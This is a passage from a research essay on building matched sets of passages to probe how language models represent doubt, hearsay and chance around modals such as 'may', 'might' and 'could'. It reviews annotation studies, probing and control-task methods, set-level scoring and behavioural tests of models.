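Also, the readers approved only the choice between root and epistemic senses. The epistemic items presumably describe some kind of doubt, but the validation doesn't show whether a reader would attribute it to a missing fact, an unreliable report or an open outcome.

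### Whether "may" is stronger than "might"

The items by Tulling and colleagues don't include "might", which many English speakers learn to regard as weaker than "may". Filipovic tested this in *May vs. Might in native vs. non-native English* by asking people in Britain to act as jurors. They read witnesses' descriptions of events and rated how possible the events were and how certain the witness seemed. Native speakers rated the two verbs alike, but non-native speakers gave "may" much higher ratings on both scales, whatever their first language.

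Filipovic blames language teaching. A Collins grammar guide calls "might" more tentative than "may", and two textbooks by Swan and Walter connect it with a smaller possibility. All the non-native participants said afterwards that they had found it convenient to remember the two verbs as having different meanings. The large reference grammars make weaker claims. Huddleston and Pullum, for instance, say only that "might" can be weaker for some speakers. The native participants' ratings are consistent with this, although an average can hide a few people who do make the distinction.

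If the doubt passages used "may" and the chance passages "might", someone who learned English from these textbooks would see a difference in degree as well as in kind. Keeping the modal fixed within a matched set removes this problem. Researchers who compare ratings across sets with different modals would still have it, and would need to know their raters' first languages.

Filipovic also reports that only 4% of the 2,515 occurrences of "might have been" in the British National Corpus concern something that the speaker knows didn't happen. In the rest, the speaker doesn't know whether it did. The past-chance reading of "The red team might have started on Monday" is the rarer kind, so a passage has to state clearly that the team didn't start. Otherwise, readers will take the sentence as ordinary doubt. The count covers only the verb "be", and the share could be different for other verbs.

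### Senses assigned by way of a translation

Having a panel of readers check each interpretation is practical for a few hundred items. Larger collections start from existing text, and someone then has to decide what each modal means. Zhou and colleagues used translations to decide this when they built EPOS in 2015.

*Multilingual Modal Sense Classification using a Convolutional Neural Network* (Marasović and Frank, 2016) describes the method used to build EPOS. The method needs a parallel corpus, a collection of texts with their translations, and EPOS uses European Parliament debates and film subtitles. The builders first listed expressions that have only one of the relevant senses, such as German "erlauben" ("permit"). They then searched for sentence pairs in which such an expression corresponds to an English modal, and gave the modal the sense of the expression, so no annotator had to read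 the sentence. For example, if the German version of "You may leave" uses "erlauben", "may" counts as permission.

When the builders checked 420 of these labels, 92% were right, so about 34 were wrong. Errors could arise when a translator replaces a modal with something that merely suits the situation, or when software matches the wrong words. Having 8% of labels wrong is a manageable problem for a probe, though even one that recognised every sense correctly would score only about 92% on test data with the same share of errors.

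The selection of sentences is probably a bigger problem. The search finds an English modal only if the German has an unambiguous expression in its place, so EPOS is likely to contain clearer cases than ordinary text does. The proportion of each sense also depends on which expressions the builders listed.

The balanced version also has a problem, because its builders equalized the counts by discarding some sentences and repeating others. It has 950 root and 950 epistemic examples of "may", but Başar and colleagues count only 134 root examples in the original. If the 950 come from those 134, each sentence occurs about seven times on average. A random split would then put copies of the same sentences in both the training and test sets, and a probe could score well by memorizing them.

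### Annotators who choose from a list

The more common method is to ask people. Owan, Gini and Kang (2022), in *Quirk or Palmer*, collected labels for 4,540 utterances from online conversations, each with a single modal. Three crowd workers labelled every utterance under each of two schemes from the linguistic literature. Palmer's scheme has three labels: epistemic, deontic (permission and obligation) and dynamic (ability, volition and circumstances). Quirk's has eight, including possibility, ability, permission, logical necessity and tentative inference. Their dataset, MoVerb, contains 27,240 judgements.

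Two annotators agreed 58% of the time under Quirk's scheme and 60% under Palmer's. Owan and colleagues don't give this figure for each modal, but they do count the utterances on which at least two of the three annotators chose the same label. For the modals that matter most here, the shares are as follows:

| Modal | Utterances | Majority under Quirk (8 labels) | Majority under Palmer (3 labels) |
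|---|---|---|---|
| may | 179 | 85% | 90% |
| might | 395 | 88% | 91% |
| could | 508 | 88% | 91% |
| must | 543 | 79% | 96% |
| all eight modals | 4,540 | 78% | 90% |

The right-hand column looks better than it is. Three people who pick among three labels at random will produce a majority 78% of the time, because they can disagree completely only by using all three. With eight labels, random choices produce a majority just 34% of the time. A fairer comparison uses a coefficient called kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by luck,

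$$\kappa=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

where $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected if annotators assigned the labels at random but in the usual proportions. Using the proportions among the utterances with a majority label, $A_e$ is about 0.18 for Quirk and 0.37 for Palmer. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.49 for Quirk and 0.36 for Palmer, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than luck. The annotators coped better with eight concrete labels than with three abstract ones, which is also the conclusion that Owan and colleagues draw.

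Low agreement can come from overlapping labels rather than different readings of a sentence. "Must" had one of the lower rates of agreement under Quirk's categories and the highest under Palmer's. In utterances such as "You must have been so happy", annotators used Quirk's "logical necessity" and "tentative inference" interchangeably, and both fall under "epistemic" in Palmer's scheme. They seem to have understood the sentence the same way but labelled it differently.

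A second source of disagreement is harder to remove. For "I may go to the store today", annotators often chose either possibility or ability. The speaker is presumably able to go to the store, but "may" doesn't express that. Some annotators labelled what they could infer from the utterance, while others labelled the meaning of the verb itself. Asking for the "sense" of "may" in the red-team passages would probably cause the same confusion, and asking plainly why the speaker is unsure seems safer.

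About 100 workers labeled under Quirk's scheme, but three of them supplied almost half of the labels. If some of those three had been different people, agreement could have been noticeably higher or lower.

### Why scientists use a modal

Asking about the writer's reason instead of the verb's sense has been tried on scientific papers, where Henning, Macher and colleagues (2022), in *MIST*, annotated 3,737 modals from five fields. Their aim was practical. A program that collects findings from papers shouldn't store a guess as if it were a result, and the usual three senses don't separate these cases finely enough. They therefore defined seven reasons for using a modal:

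- Feasibility: somebody can do or achieve something.
- Capability: a thing has a certain property or capacity.
- Inference: the author has concluded something from given information.
- Speculation: the author is guessing.
- Options: there are several possibilities.
- Deontic: the author expresses a wish, requirement or obligation.
- Rhetorical: the modal belongs to a fixed phrase, such as "It can be seen in Figure 1 that".

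The most relevant pair here is speculation, meaning a writer's guess, and options, meaning a set of open possibilities. At first, the scheme had a single label for both, "uncertainty", which some annotators used far more than others. Henning and colleagues then split the label and had two people relabel the affected modals. On 166 modals that both of them labelled, they agreed well, scoring 87 out of 100 for speculation and 84 for options. So people can distinguish the two when each has its own label.

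The subject of a paper often indicates whether "may" marks speculation or options. The word alone doesn't, since it has 257 speculation labels and 205 options labels. When "may" expresses uncertainty, it mostly marks speculation in agriculture and earth science, and options in computer science and computational linguistics. A classifier that recognised words such as "algorithm" and "soil" would do quite well, for the same reason that a search for "lots" and "told" solves the three red-team passages.

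When a paper says that a program "may" use one of two methods, the modal expresses an option rather than chance, because a person will choose the method. The chance reading needs a random process, which no label in MIST requires.

Twenty-two percent of the modals carry more than one label. A writer who says that urban ecosystems "could" store much of the carbon on land is describing a capability and also admitting that it is unproven. An annotator who had to choose one label would have to leave out one of these meanings. For doubt, hearsay and chance, the equivalent of allowing more than one label would be to ask separately whether the matter is settled and whether the speaker relies on a report.

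Henning and colleagues also calculate kappa for each modal and each label instead of reporting one agreement score for all modals together. The labels are so unevenly spread over the verbs that a high overall score could simply mean that annotators can tell "must" from "can". Probes have the same problem when they succeed by recognising the modal.

### How strongly the modal predicts the sense

Başar and colleagues cite counts from mostly written American English, in which "may" is usually epistemic and "must" is usually root. The two verbs are used quite differently in other kinds of text.

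van Dooren, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Figuring Out Root and Epistemic Uses of Modals*, studied recordings of 12 British mothers talking to their two-year-olds. They read every modal in its context and classified it as root or epistemic. On 500 sentences that two people coded, kappa was 0.95. That is far above the MoVerb figures, probably because trained coders had only two senses to choose from and whole conversations to go by.

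The table adds three collections that appear in the work of Marasović and Frank and of Başar and colleagues: MPQA (news), MASC (19 genres), and EPOS.

| Text | "May" epistemic | "Must" epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly written American English | 83% | 16% |
| News (MPQA) | 94% | 12% |
| Nineteen genres (MASC) | 83% | 20% |
| Parliament and subtitles (EPOS) | 87% | 60% |
| Online conversation (MoVerb, Palmer's labels) | 61% | 92% |
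| British mothers to two-year-olds | 44% | 65% |

The majority sense of "must" clearly reverses between the first row and the last. The mothers used it 452 times, and 293 of those uses were epistemic. The reversal for "may" is much less certain, because the mothers used it only 39 times, 22 of them in a root sense. With so few cases, the true share of root uses could be anywhere between about 41% and 72%. van Dooren and colleagues describe "may" as mostly epistemic, which doesn't match their table. The data show only that "may" was less often epistemic in this speech than in writing.

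Speaking to children is probably not the whole explanation. "Must" is even more often epistemic in MoVerb, where adults write to each other about their experiences. Their responses are likely to include sentences like "That must have been terrible". The mothers' recordings differ from the written counts in being spoken, British and addressed to toddlers, and van Dooren and colleagues can't say how much each difference contributes.

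A classifier that has learned how written American English usually uses "may" and "must" will label "may" epistemic and "must" root. On a set with equal numbers of both verbs, its accuracy would fall from 83.5% at the written rates to 39% at the rates of the mothers' speech, which is below chance. Testing a probe on a second kind of text can therefore reveal that it relied on the modal, but only if the two kinds of text use the modals differently enough. MPQA and MASC do not, since on equal numbers of both verbs the same labels would be right about 91% of the time in MPQA and 81% in MASC.

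Other words in the sentence can also indicate the modal's sense. In the mothers' speech, epistemic modals appeared more often with forms such as "have fallen" or "be running", and root modals more often with plain verbs. If someone draws sentences from a corpus and balances only the modals, the form of the next verb will still predict the sense, a problem that identical target sentences avoid.

### Hearsay and chance in annotated text

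Readers confirmed the interpretations in the experiments above, but only for a few items. The corpora provide thousands of natural examples and show how uneven usage is, but their labels rarely mark hearsay or chance.

Owan and colleagues list a scheme by Nissim and colleagues that gives epistemic modality a subdivision for evidence, which could in principle include reports. Its corpus contains only 32 modal verbs, and a larger English corpus with such a label might not add many reports. If "may" doesn't mark a report by itself, the evidence for hearsay is in the surrounding sentences, and an annotator who looks only at the modal will miss it. German is more promising, because speakers can use "soll" to pass on someone else's claim. Marasović and Frank's German data include 1,000 training examples in which "sollen" is epistemic. Some of these may well be hearsay, but the labels don't separate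 hearsay from the speaker's own conclusions.

There is a little more evidence on chance. Van Dooren and colleagues counted all 1,218 uses of "might" by the mothers as epistemic, but marked 434 of them (36%) as possibly "metaphysical", the linguists' term for a possibility that exists because the past and present leave the future open. In MoVerb, annotators gave 30% of the uses of "might" the label "dynamic", which includes possibilities that depend on circumstances. The two shares are similar, but the MoVerb figure deserves little trust because the same annotators labelled another 5% as deontic, although "might" doesn't normally grant permission or impose a duty.

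The 434 utterances are probably the best existing source of natural sentences with a chance reading, and their coding is public. They would need sorting first, because only some of them will involve anything like a random draw or a coin toss. A mother who says that a tower of bricks might fall is talking about an open future, but she may also not know how steady the tower is.

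## Building a matched set step by step

No known corpus contains passages that use the same modal to express doubt, hearsay and chance, so someone has to write them. The target sentence comes first, because no context can fix a target that excludes one of these readings or allows the modal to mean permission.

### A target that allows all three readings

"The red team may start on Monday" is good enough to introduce the design, but its "may" can grant permission, and with "could" the sentence can be about the team's fitness. "The red team may face the champions on Monday" largely avoids both problems if a draw decides who faces the champions. The match is also still to come in every version, whether or not the draw has taken place. "The coin may land heads" works only before the coin lands, because afterwards a speaker has to say "may have landed", which changes the target sentence.

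"Might" and "could" fit this target as well as "may" does, so each of the three contexts can appear with all three modals, for nine passages in total. "Must" doesn't fit, because it would present the red team's match as certain or compulsory. Each passage's label describes the situation, not a sense of the verb, since none of these modals marks hearsay by itself.

### Context before the modal or a paraphrase after it

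A writer can fix the reading in advance, with a context, or afterwards, with a paraphrase, as in "The red team may face the champions on Monday; that is, nobody has told me the result." For hearsay the ending could be "that is, a colleague says so", and for chance "that is, nobody has held the draw yet". Paraphrases are short and hard to misread, but they come too late to affect how a left-to-right language model processes the modal.

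To see why, write $s_t$ for the token at position $t$ (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the activation there after layer $\ell$. Then

$$h_t^{(0)}=e(s_t,t),\qquad h_t^{(\ell)}=F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

Before the first layer, the activation at position $t$ depends only on the token there and its position. Each layer then computes the activation at $t$ from the previous layer's activations at positions 1 to $t$, so in every layer it depends only on the tokens up to $t$. If two texts have the same tokens up to and including position $t$, they therefore have the same activation at $t$ in every layer, apart from rounding errors.

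All three paraphrased sentences begin with "The red team may". A probe that reads the activation at "may" gets the same input three times with three different labels, so it can classify only one of them correctly, regardless of the model's size or the probe's design.

In practice, any change to the context before the target changes the activation at "may". Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at their last token. The proof covers standard left-to-right models with random starting weights and any finite number of training steps. They also found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. The theorem applies here because the text up to and including "may" is itself a prompt that ends in "may".

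So showing that the activations at "may" differ between doubt and chance contexts proves nothing about uncertainty, because moving a comma would also change them. The theorem doesn't establish how large the differences are or whether a simple probe can use them, but it is a reason to keep the probe simple. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. Such a probe could learn to distinguish the kinds of uncertainty even if the model never had.

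The model also processes the target itself from left to right. At "may", it hasn't yet processed "face the champions", and the sentence could still end with "withdraw" instead. A context about the draw makes the intended ending likely, but it is safer to read the activation at the target's final full stop as well as at "may". Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) read the activation at the full stop in *Is This Just Fantasy?* when they compared sentences about probable, improbable and impossible events.

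If a dataset does use paraphrases, the probe has to read somewhere after them, because they end in different words and a probe on the last token would read those words. Adding the same closing sentence after all three helps, though activations at the end of a text can be fragile. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) used such activations to judge which of two sentences was closer in meaning to a third. The method worked well until they appended one random token to every sentence.

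Their own solution was to give the model the text twice and take the activations from the second copy. They tested it on Mistral-7B with sentences that begin the same way but end differently. When the model processes each sentence once, the activations for the shared beginning are identical. In the second copy, these activations were typically more alike when the endings had similar meanings, so they contained information from the endings. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) explains that every token in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy.

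A probe at the second "may" could therefore use the paraphrase. But repetition turns the paraphrase into a context before the modal, with all the problems of contexts, and makes the passage less natural. Masked models such as RoBERTa use the words on both sides of a position, so paraphrases can work in them without repetition. For left-to-right models, contexts are the better choice. Paraphrases are still useful in questionnaires, where readers can pick the one that matches the passage.

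### Making the passages equal in other respects

Passages about doubt tend to say that the organisers "held" the draw, while passages about chance tend to say that they "will hold" it. Citing a timetable avoids this difference in tense, because "The timetable has the draw at ten" is in the present tense whether or not ten o'clock has passed. The contexts should also have the same number of tokens, because $e(s_t,t)$ includes the position and a probe could otherwise use the position of "may" to distinguish the kinds of uncertainty.

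Likelihood is harder to equalise, because a colleague's report that the red team won the draw makes the red team the more likely winner. One solution is to add a contradictory report. If Ana says the red team won and Ben says the blue team won, the speaker still has only reports to go on, and neither team is more likely to have won.

An even chance has another advantage, which follows from work by Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*. They found that people give more extreme probabilities for matters they regard as knowable. Among 150 college basketball fans, each extra point on a seven-point scale of knowability moved the estimate about 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. Their model is

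$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{\hat s(A)}{\hat s(B)}\right)^{k},$$

where $p$ is the judged probability of outcome $A$, $\hat s(A)$ and $\hat s(B)$ are the strength of the evidence for $A$ and for the alternative $B$, and $k$ is larger for matters that seem knowable. Suppose the evidence for the red team is three times as strong as for the blue team. With $k=1$, the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability is 75%. With $k=2$, the odds are 9 to 1 and the probability is 90%. Readers could then give the doubt and chance passages different probabilities even though both state the same facts. If the evidence is equal, the ratio is 1, and raising it to any power leaves the probability at 50%.

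### Rating kind and degree separately

Readers then have to confirm that each passage conveys the intended kind of uncertainty. Tannenbaum and colleagues measured this by having people rate ten statements about the outcome of a game, such as that it "has an element of randomness" or becomes more predictable with additional knowledge. They reversed the randomness ratings and averaged all ten into one score. That suited their purpose, but here a single score would not identify passages that readers rate high or low on both knowability and randomness. Ratings of 7 for both average 4, because the reversed 7 counts as 1, and ratings of 1 for both also average 4.

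Such cases may be common, since *Modeling the Subjective Perception of Uncertainty* reports a strong correlation between the two perceptions in a study of 185 people. It also reports that two questions measured them at least as well as the longer, established scale, so a short questionnaire should be enough.

General questions about randomness don't separate a draw that has taken place from one that hasn't, and they don't mention reports. More concrete questions would be:

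- When the speaker said this, could anyone have found out who would face the champions?
- Is the speaker relying on what somebody said about who will face them?
- How likely does the speaker think it is that the red team will face them, from 0 to 100?
- Does "may" mean "is allowed to" here?

The intended answers to the first two questions are yes and no for doubt, yes and yes for hearsay, and no and no for chance. The likelihood question should go to a different group of readers, so that thinking about randomness doesn't affect their numbers. Each reader should see only one passage from any set, because readers who see passages side by side tend to look for differences.

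A reasonable rule is to keep a passage if at least 80% of 20 readers give the intended answer to each question about kind and almost nobody reads "may" as permission. If individual likelihood ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two averages of 20 readers has a standard error of about 6 points, so rejecting sets with a difference of more than 5 points would discard many sound ones. It is better to compare the average likelihoods over the whole dataset and remove only sets with very large differences.

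A set is useless if any of its passages is missing, so one failed passage removes the whole set. If one passage in ten fails independently, 27% of the sets are lost. The researchers should fix these rules before they run any model. Similarly, in *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) registered the threshold that defined their labels before they trained a probe.

Filtering by agreement favours obvious passages. Readers will agree most readily that a passage is about chance if it mentions dice, but such passages are also the easiest to label for a classifier that only looks for words.

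### When a word in the context gives the label away

Even when the modal is fixed, other words such as "heard" and "dice" can reveal the label. Reading the activation at "may" doesn't prevent this, because that activation also carries information from earlier words. A probe that responds to "dice" could label every passage correctly, so its success would not be evidence that the model connects the dice with the match.

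The context has to make clear which reading of the modal verb is intended, but no single word should be enough to reveal it. Several methods can ensure this, and they work best together.

The easiest step is to write several unrelated contexts for each kind of uncertainty. Chance passages can be about a sports draw, a medical trial that assigns patients at random, or a tax office that picks returns to audit. Then a probe can't rely on the word "dice" alone, but it may still learn a slightly broader cue, such as a group of related words that includes "dice", "raffle" and "random". Doubt passages should therefore also mention random processes, but ones that have already run.

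If every context appears in both the training and test data, the probe can memorise the contexts. Researchers should therefore hold out whole families, where a family contains every passage based on the same situation, including rewordings. Mishra and colleagues did this with 155 families of physics problems. Each family had four versions that differed in one irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. Their probe predicted whether the detail would noticeably reduce the model's confidence in the correct answer. They trained it on 134 of the 135 families in that experiment and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each family had been tested once.

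The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sensitive family above a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.760. On 15 families built after training, it scored 0.820, but only about 0.67 to 0.69 among families with the same type of detail. Part of the 0.820 presumably came from telling the types apart. A matched set avoids this problem if researchers compare passages only within the set, where the topic is constant.

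Holding out families stops the probe from relying on words specific to one situation, but not on words that occur in all of them, such as "told" or "yet". To measure how well such words predict the label, researchers can train a second classifier on word counts alone, using the same split. In the physics study this classifier scored 0.651, so the probe beat it by 0.11, compared with 0.26 over guessing.

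Mishra and colleagues also trained a classifier on the model's uncertainty about its next token, and it scored 0.727, about the same as the probe. A matched-set study should include that baseline too, because doubt passages may just make the next token harder for a model to predict. Word counts also ignore order, so they miss any cue that is a phrase.

Deleting the decisive information is another way to find hidden cues. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried this on sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", where a model must decide what "it" refers to. They kept only the part with the pronoun, here "because it is too large". Nobody could answer from that alone, but a version of RoBERTa trained on a similar dataset was still right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a matched set, the equivalent is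 to delete the sentences that say whether the draw has taken place and what anyone has reported about it. If a classifier still labels more than a third of the passages correctly, the passages differ in some other way. If it doesn't, there may still be a cue in the deleted sentences.

### What control tasks can add

Control tasks give inputs arbitrary labels to show how well a probe can do by memorising. In Hewitt and Liang's study of part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the arbitrary ones. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The extra layer barely improved accuracy on the real labels but made memorising much easier, which is a good argument for the linear probe.

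Arbitrary labels for the modals would be pointless because there are only three modals. Arbitrary labels for families seem more promising, but they conflict with holding families out. A probe can learn an arbitrary label only if the labelled item occurs in the training data, so it can do no better than chance on a held-out family, however well it memorises.

The labels should therefore be assigned to something that recurs across families, such as the names of the people who make the reports. If every passage with Ana has label 1, every passage with Carl label 2 and every passage with Dora label 3, a probe at "may" can learn the labels only by recovering the name from the activation. High accuracy would show that individual context words are easy to read there. Words like "told" would probably be easy to read too, which would make the main result more suspect.

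A low score is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on arbitrary labels fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that no method can do better on such tasks than a lookup table that repeats the labels it saw in training.

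Control tasks also don't detect shortcuts. A probe that relies on the word "told" would do well on hearsay in new families and badly on arbitrary labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says a large gap between real and arbitrary labels indicates that the activations encode the property in question, but that claim is too strong for this design. Shuffling the real labels within each set shows how high a score can get by luck, especially if the researchers try every layer and report the best one, but a probe that relies on a lexical cue will still pass this test easily.

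### The same words for different kinds

A more direct remedy is to write contexts that use the same words but describe different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose it is noon. "The timetable has the draw at ten and the briefing at two" means the draw has happened, and someone who hasn't seen the result is in doubt. "The timetable has the briefing at ten and the draw at two" means the draw hasn't happened yet, and the outcome still depends on chance. Both sentences contain the same words, so a word-count classifier has to give them the same label.

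Lepori and colleagues used sentence pairs of this type, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", to test whether a model's activations separate probable events from nonsensical ones. They derived directions in the activations from one dataset and tested them on others, which is a stricter version of holding out families.

If "the draw at two" occurs only in chance passages, a classifier that counts groups of neighbouring words can still use the phrase as a cue. Other versions of the passage should therefore put the draw at two when the time is already four. The order of the two events should also be balanced, or the probe could learn that the draw comes first in doubt passages.

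The sentences also become harder to understand. A model has to compare times before it can tell the kinds apart, so a probe may fail because the model didn't make that comparison. A dataset also needs some easier passages, even though they are more open to shortcuts.

Even a probe that succeeds on the difficult passages might only detect that a draw is still to come. That is closer to the target than detecting the word "dice", because the definition of chance includes whether the matter is settled. But the probe also needs to detect whether the draw decides the opponent in the match. Passages in which the opponent is already settled and the pending draw decides who gets a parking space can test for this. If the probe labels these passages "chance", it is detecting a pending draw regardless of what the draw decides.

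### Scoring whole sets

Ordinary accuracy counts each passage separately, which is too generous. Elazar and colleagues give a group of related inputs the score of its worst member,

$$\text{groupScore}(x_i)=\min_j f(x_{ij}),$$

where $x_{ij}$ is member $j$ of group $i$ and $f$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A matched set therefore earns a point only if the classifier labels all three passages correctly.

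A classifier that reads only the target sentence gives all three the same label, so it gets one third of the passages and none of the sets. Guessing at random also gets one third of the passages, but all three guesses in a set are right with probability $(1/3)^3$, or 1 in 27. Set scores also expose classifiers that have learned only part of the distinction:

| What the classifier does | Passages correct | Sets correct |
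|---|---|---|
| Reads only the target sentence | 33% | 0% |
| Guesses each passage independently | 33% | 3.7% |
| Assigns the three labels in random order within each set | 33% | 16.7% |
| Recognises reports and labels the rest "doubt" | 67% | 0% |
| Recognises reports and guesses between doubt and chance | 67% | 25% |

The third row shows why a classifier should label each passage without information about which others belong to the same set. If it can use the fact that every set contains each kind once, it can get one set in six right by luck.

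Models can score much lower on pairs than on single stories. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) wrote paired stories about a hidden toy and asked models to choose between "must" and "may". The evidence leaves one possible hiding place in one story and several in the other. Qwen2-7B was right on 51.2% of single stories but only 2.4% of pairs, whereas guessing independently on each story would get about a quarter of the pairs right. These figures imply that it gave the same answer to both stories in nearly 98% of pairs, and so got exactly one right. Qwen2.5-72B scored 95.3% on single stories and 90.7% on pairs.

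Set scoring doesn't remove cues that cover a whole set, such as a different telltale word for each kind of uncertainty. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method.

The number of sets can also make a result look more precise than it is. Li and colleagues generated their 150 stories from five templates, and stories from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. To account for such dependence, Mishra and colleagues resampled whole families with replacement 10,000 times and measured how much the result varied. Researchers using matched sets should also resample whole families rather than treat each set as independent evidence.

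### A complete item

The following set is an illustration that no readers have rated yet. All three passages begin with "The red team and the blue team entered yesterday's raffle for new shirts and today's draw for Monday's match against the champions." They continue as follows:

- Doubt: The timetable has the draw at ten and the briefing at two, and it is now noon. Ana told me that the red team won the raffle, and Ben told me that the blue team did. I have heard nothing about the draw. The red team may face the champions on Monday.
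- Hearsay: The timetable has the draw at ten and the briefing at two, and it is now noon. Ana told me that the red team won the draw, and Ben told me that the blue team did. I have heard nothing about the raffle. The red team may face the champions on Monday.
- Chance: The timetable has the briefing at ten and the draw at two, and it is now noon. Ana told me that the red team won the raffle, and Ben told me that the blue team did. I have heard nothing about the draw. The red team may face the champions on Monday.

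The passages contain exactly the same words, including "told" and "heard", so neither length nor word counts can distinguish them. Swapping "draw" and "raffle" in the two sentences about what the speaker has heard turns the doubt passage into the hearsay passage. Swapping "draw" and "briefing" in the timetable turns the doubt passage into the chance passage. In each passage, the red team's chance of facing the champions should be about one half.

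In this version, "won the draw" occurs only in the hearsay passage. A second version swaps "draw" and "raffle" throughout, so that the raffle decides the match and "won the draw" occurs only in the doubt and chance passages. Across the two versions, the phrase occurs equally often in all three kinds of passage.

The event times need three versions: ten and two with the speaker at noon, two and six with the speaker at four, and six and ten in the evening with the speaker at eight. Each time then belongs to a finished event in one version and a future event in another, so "the draw at two" no longer indicates the kind of uncertainty. Finally, half of the passages should mention the later event first. This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions of the context. With "may", "might" and "could", the family contains 36 sets and 108 passages.

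Two additions are useful but are not part of the three-way score. One is a target without a modal, such as "The match on Monday starts at six". The other combines a report with an open outcome, as in "Ana told me that the timetable has the briefing at ten and the draw at two", where the speaker has heard about the draw from Ana and it has not happened yet.

A dataset might have ten such families, each with its own situation and sentence patterns. One about jury service could use the target "The baker may lose a week to jury duty". In both passages, the clerk has just posted the notices. The clerk draws the names before posting the notices in the doubt passage and after posting them in the chance passage. Neither passage mentions clock times, so a probe that has only learned to compare "ten" with "noon" will fail.

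All 108 passages of the sports family stay together in the split. When sports is the test family, the researchers train the probe on the other nine families and use only those nine to choose the layer and the probe's settings. They then repeat the procedure with each of the other families as the test family. On the 36 sports sets, a classifier that reads only the target would get none right, and independent guessing would get 1.3 right on average. Getting 30 right would be impressive for this family, but the sets are so similar that it should count as one success out of a possible ten.

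## Tests of what language models say when the evidence changes

Probing requires access to a model's activations, but a simpler test works with any model that answers questions. Researchers change the evidence and check whether the answer changes as it should. They have varied the amount of evidence, whether it comes as a report, how reliable the source is, and how a speaker phrases the claim. None of them used a matched set, and most let the modal vary or left it out.

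### "May" or "has to"

Li and colleagues, whose paired stories illustrated set scoring earlier, varied the amount of evidence. In one story, a peanut is hidden in a black, a purple or a blue box. The two versions differ only in whether the text rules out the black box alone or both the black and the purple box. The model then completes "The peanut _ be in the blue box" with "may" or "has to", the two options in all the prompts that Li and colleagues print. Since the peanut is already in one of the boxes, any uncertainty is doubt. The experiment therefore varies the degree of uncertainty rather than its kind, and the model chooses the modal verb instead of seeing the same one in both versions.

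Accuracy alone hides what the weaker models did. Let $a$ be the share of single stories a model got right and $b$ the share of pairs in which it got both right. Then it got exactly one story right in $2(a-b)$ of the pairs and neither in $1-2a+b$. The last two columns of this table come from those formulas:

| Model | Single stories right | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
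| Qwen2-7B | 51.2% | 2.4% | 98% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B | 55.1% | 11.8% | 87% | 2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55.2% | 11.8% | 87% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 45.1% | 54% | under 1% |
| Llama3-70B | 79.6% | 59.1% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 35% | under 1% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 91.1% | 82.2% | 18% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.3% | 90.7% | 9% | under 1% |

Qwen2-7B gave the same answer to both stories almost every time. A model gets both wrong only if it answers "may" when one box is left and "has to" when two are left, and this hardly ever happened. Nearly all the errors, even in the larger models, came from keeping the same answer when the evidence changed.

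In each of the four model families, accuracy was higher overall when "has to" was the right answer, so the models must have wrongly repeated "has to" more often than "may". Wrongly repeating "has to" is the worse mistake because it produces a false sentence: "The peanut has to be in the blue box" when two boxes are left. If only the blue box is left, "The peanut may be in the blue box" is still true on Kratzer's definition, though weaker than it could be.

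The high scores of the larger models need some caution, because the basic stories contain a lexical cue. The text says "not" twice when the answer is "has to" and once when it is "may", so counting that word is enough. A third of the 150 stories avoid the cue by asking where the peanut would be if Tom hadn't moved it yesterday. The type of story made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the larger models weren't relying on the cue. (The wording of these stories is a little odd, since English would normally use "might" or "would have to" here.)

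Li and colleagues did not test people, but they cite Ozturk and Papafragou's study of children, in which adult controls got 97% to 100% right on similar stories. The best of the eight models came close to those scores. All eight models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A second experiment used stories in which one character moves an object while another is away. The models chose "know", "believe" or "doubt" to complete eight statements about each story, some about facts and others about what a character believes. The most accurate model, Llama3.1-70B, got 73% of the single statements and 54% of the pairs right. Six of the eight models never got all eight statements about a story right, and the other two did for about 5% of the stories. Every model family did better on facts than on beliefs. This is relevant to a matched set, where a model has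 to separate what has happened from what the speaker knows about it.

### The same news as fact and as hearsay

In "Hearsay or Fact?", Jhang kept the content of the evidence the same and changed how the prompt introduces it. Each item has a picture caption and a statement about the scene, and the model estimates how likely the statement is to be true. In separate calls, the prompt adds a sentence that should make the statement more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The comparison is relevant to the hearsay reading, although the items don't need a modal and the estimate is the model's own rather than a speaker's.

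If $p_0$ is the first estimate, $p_S$ the estimate after a strengthening sentence and $p_W$ the estimate after a weakening one, the average movement in the expected direction is

$$s=\tfrac12\big[(p_S-p_0)+(p_0-p_W)\big]=\tfrac12(p_S-p_W).$$

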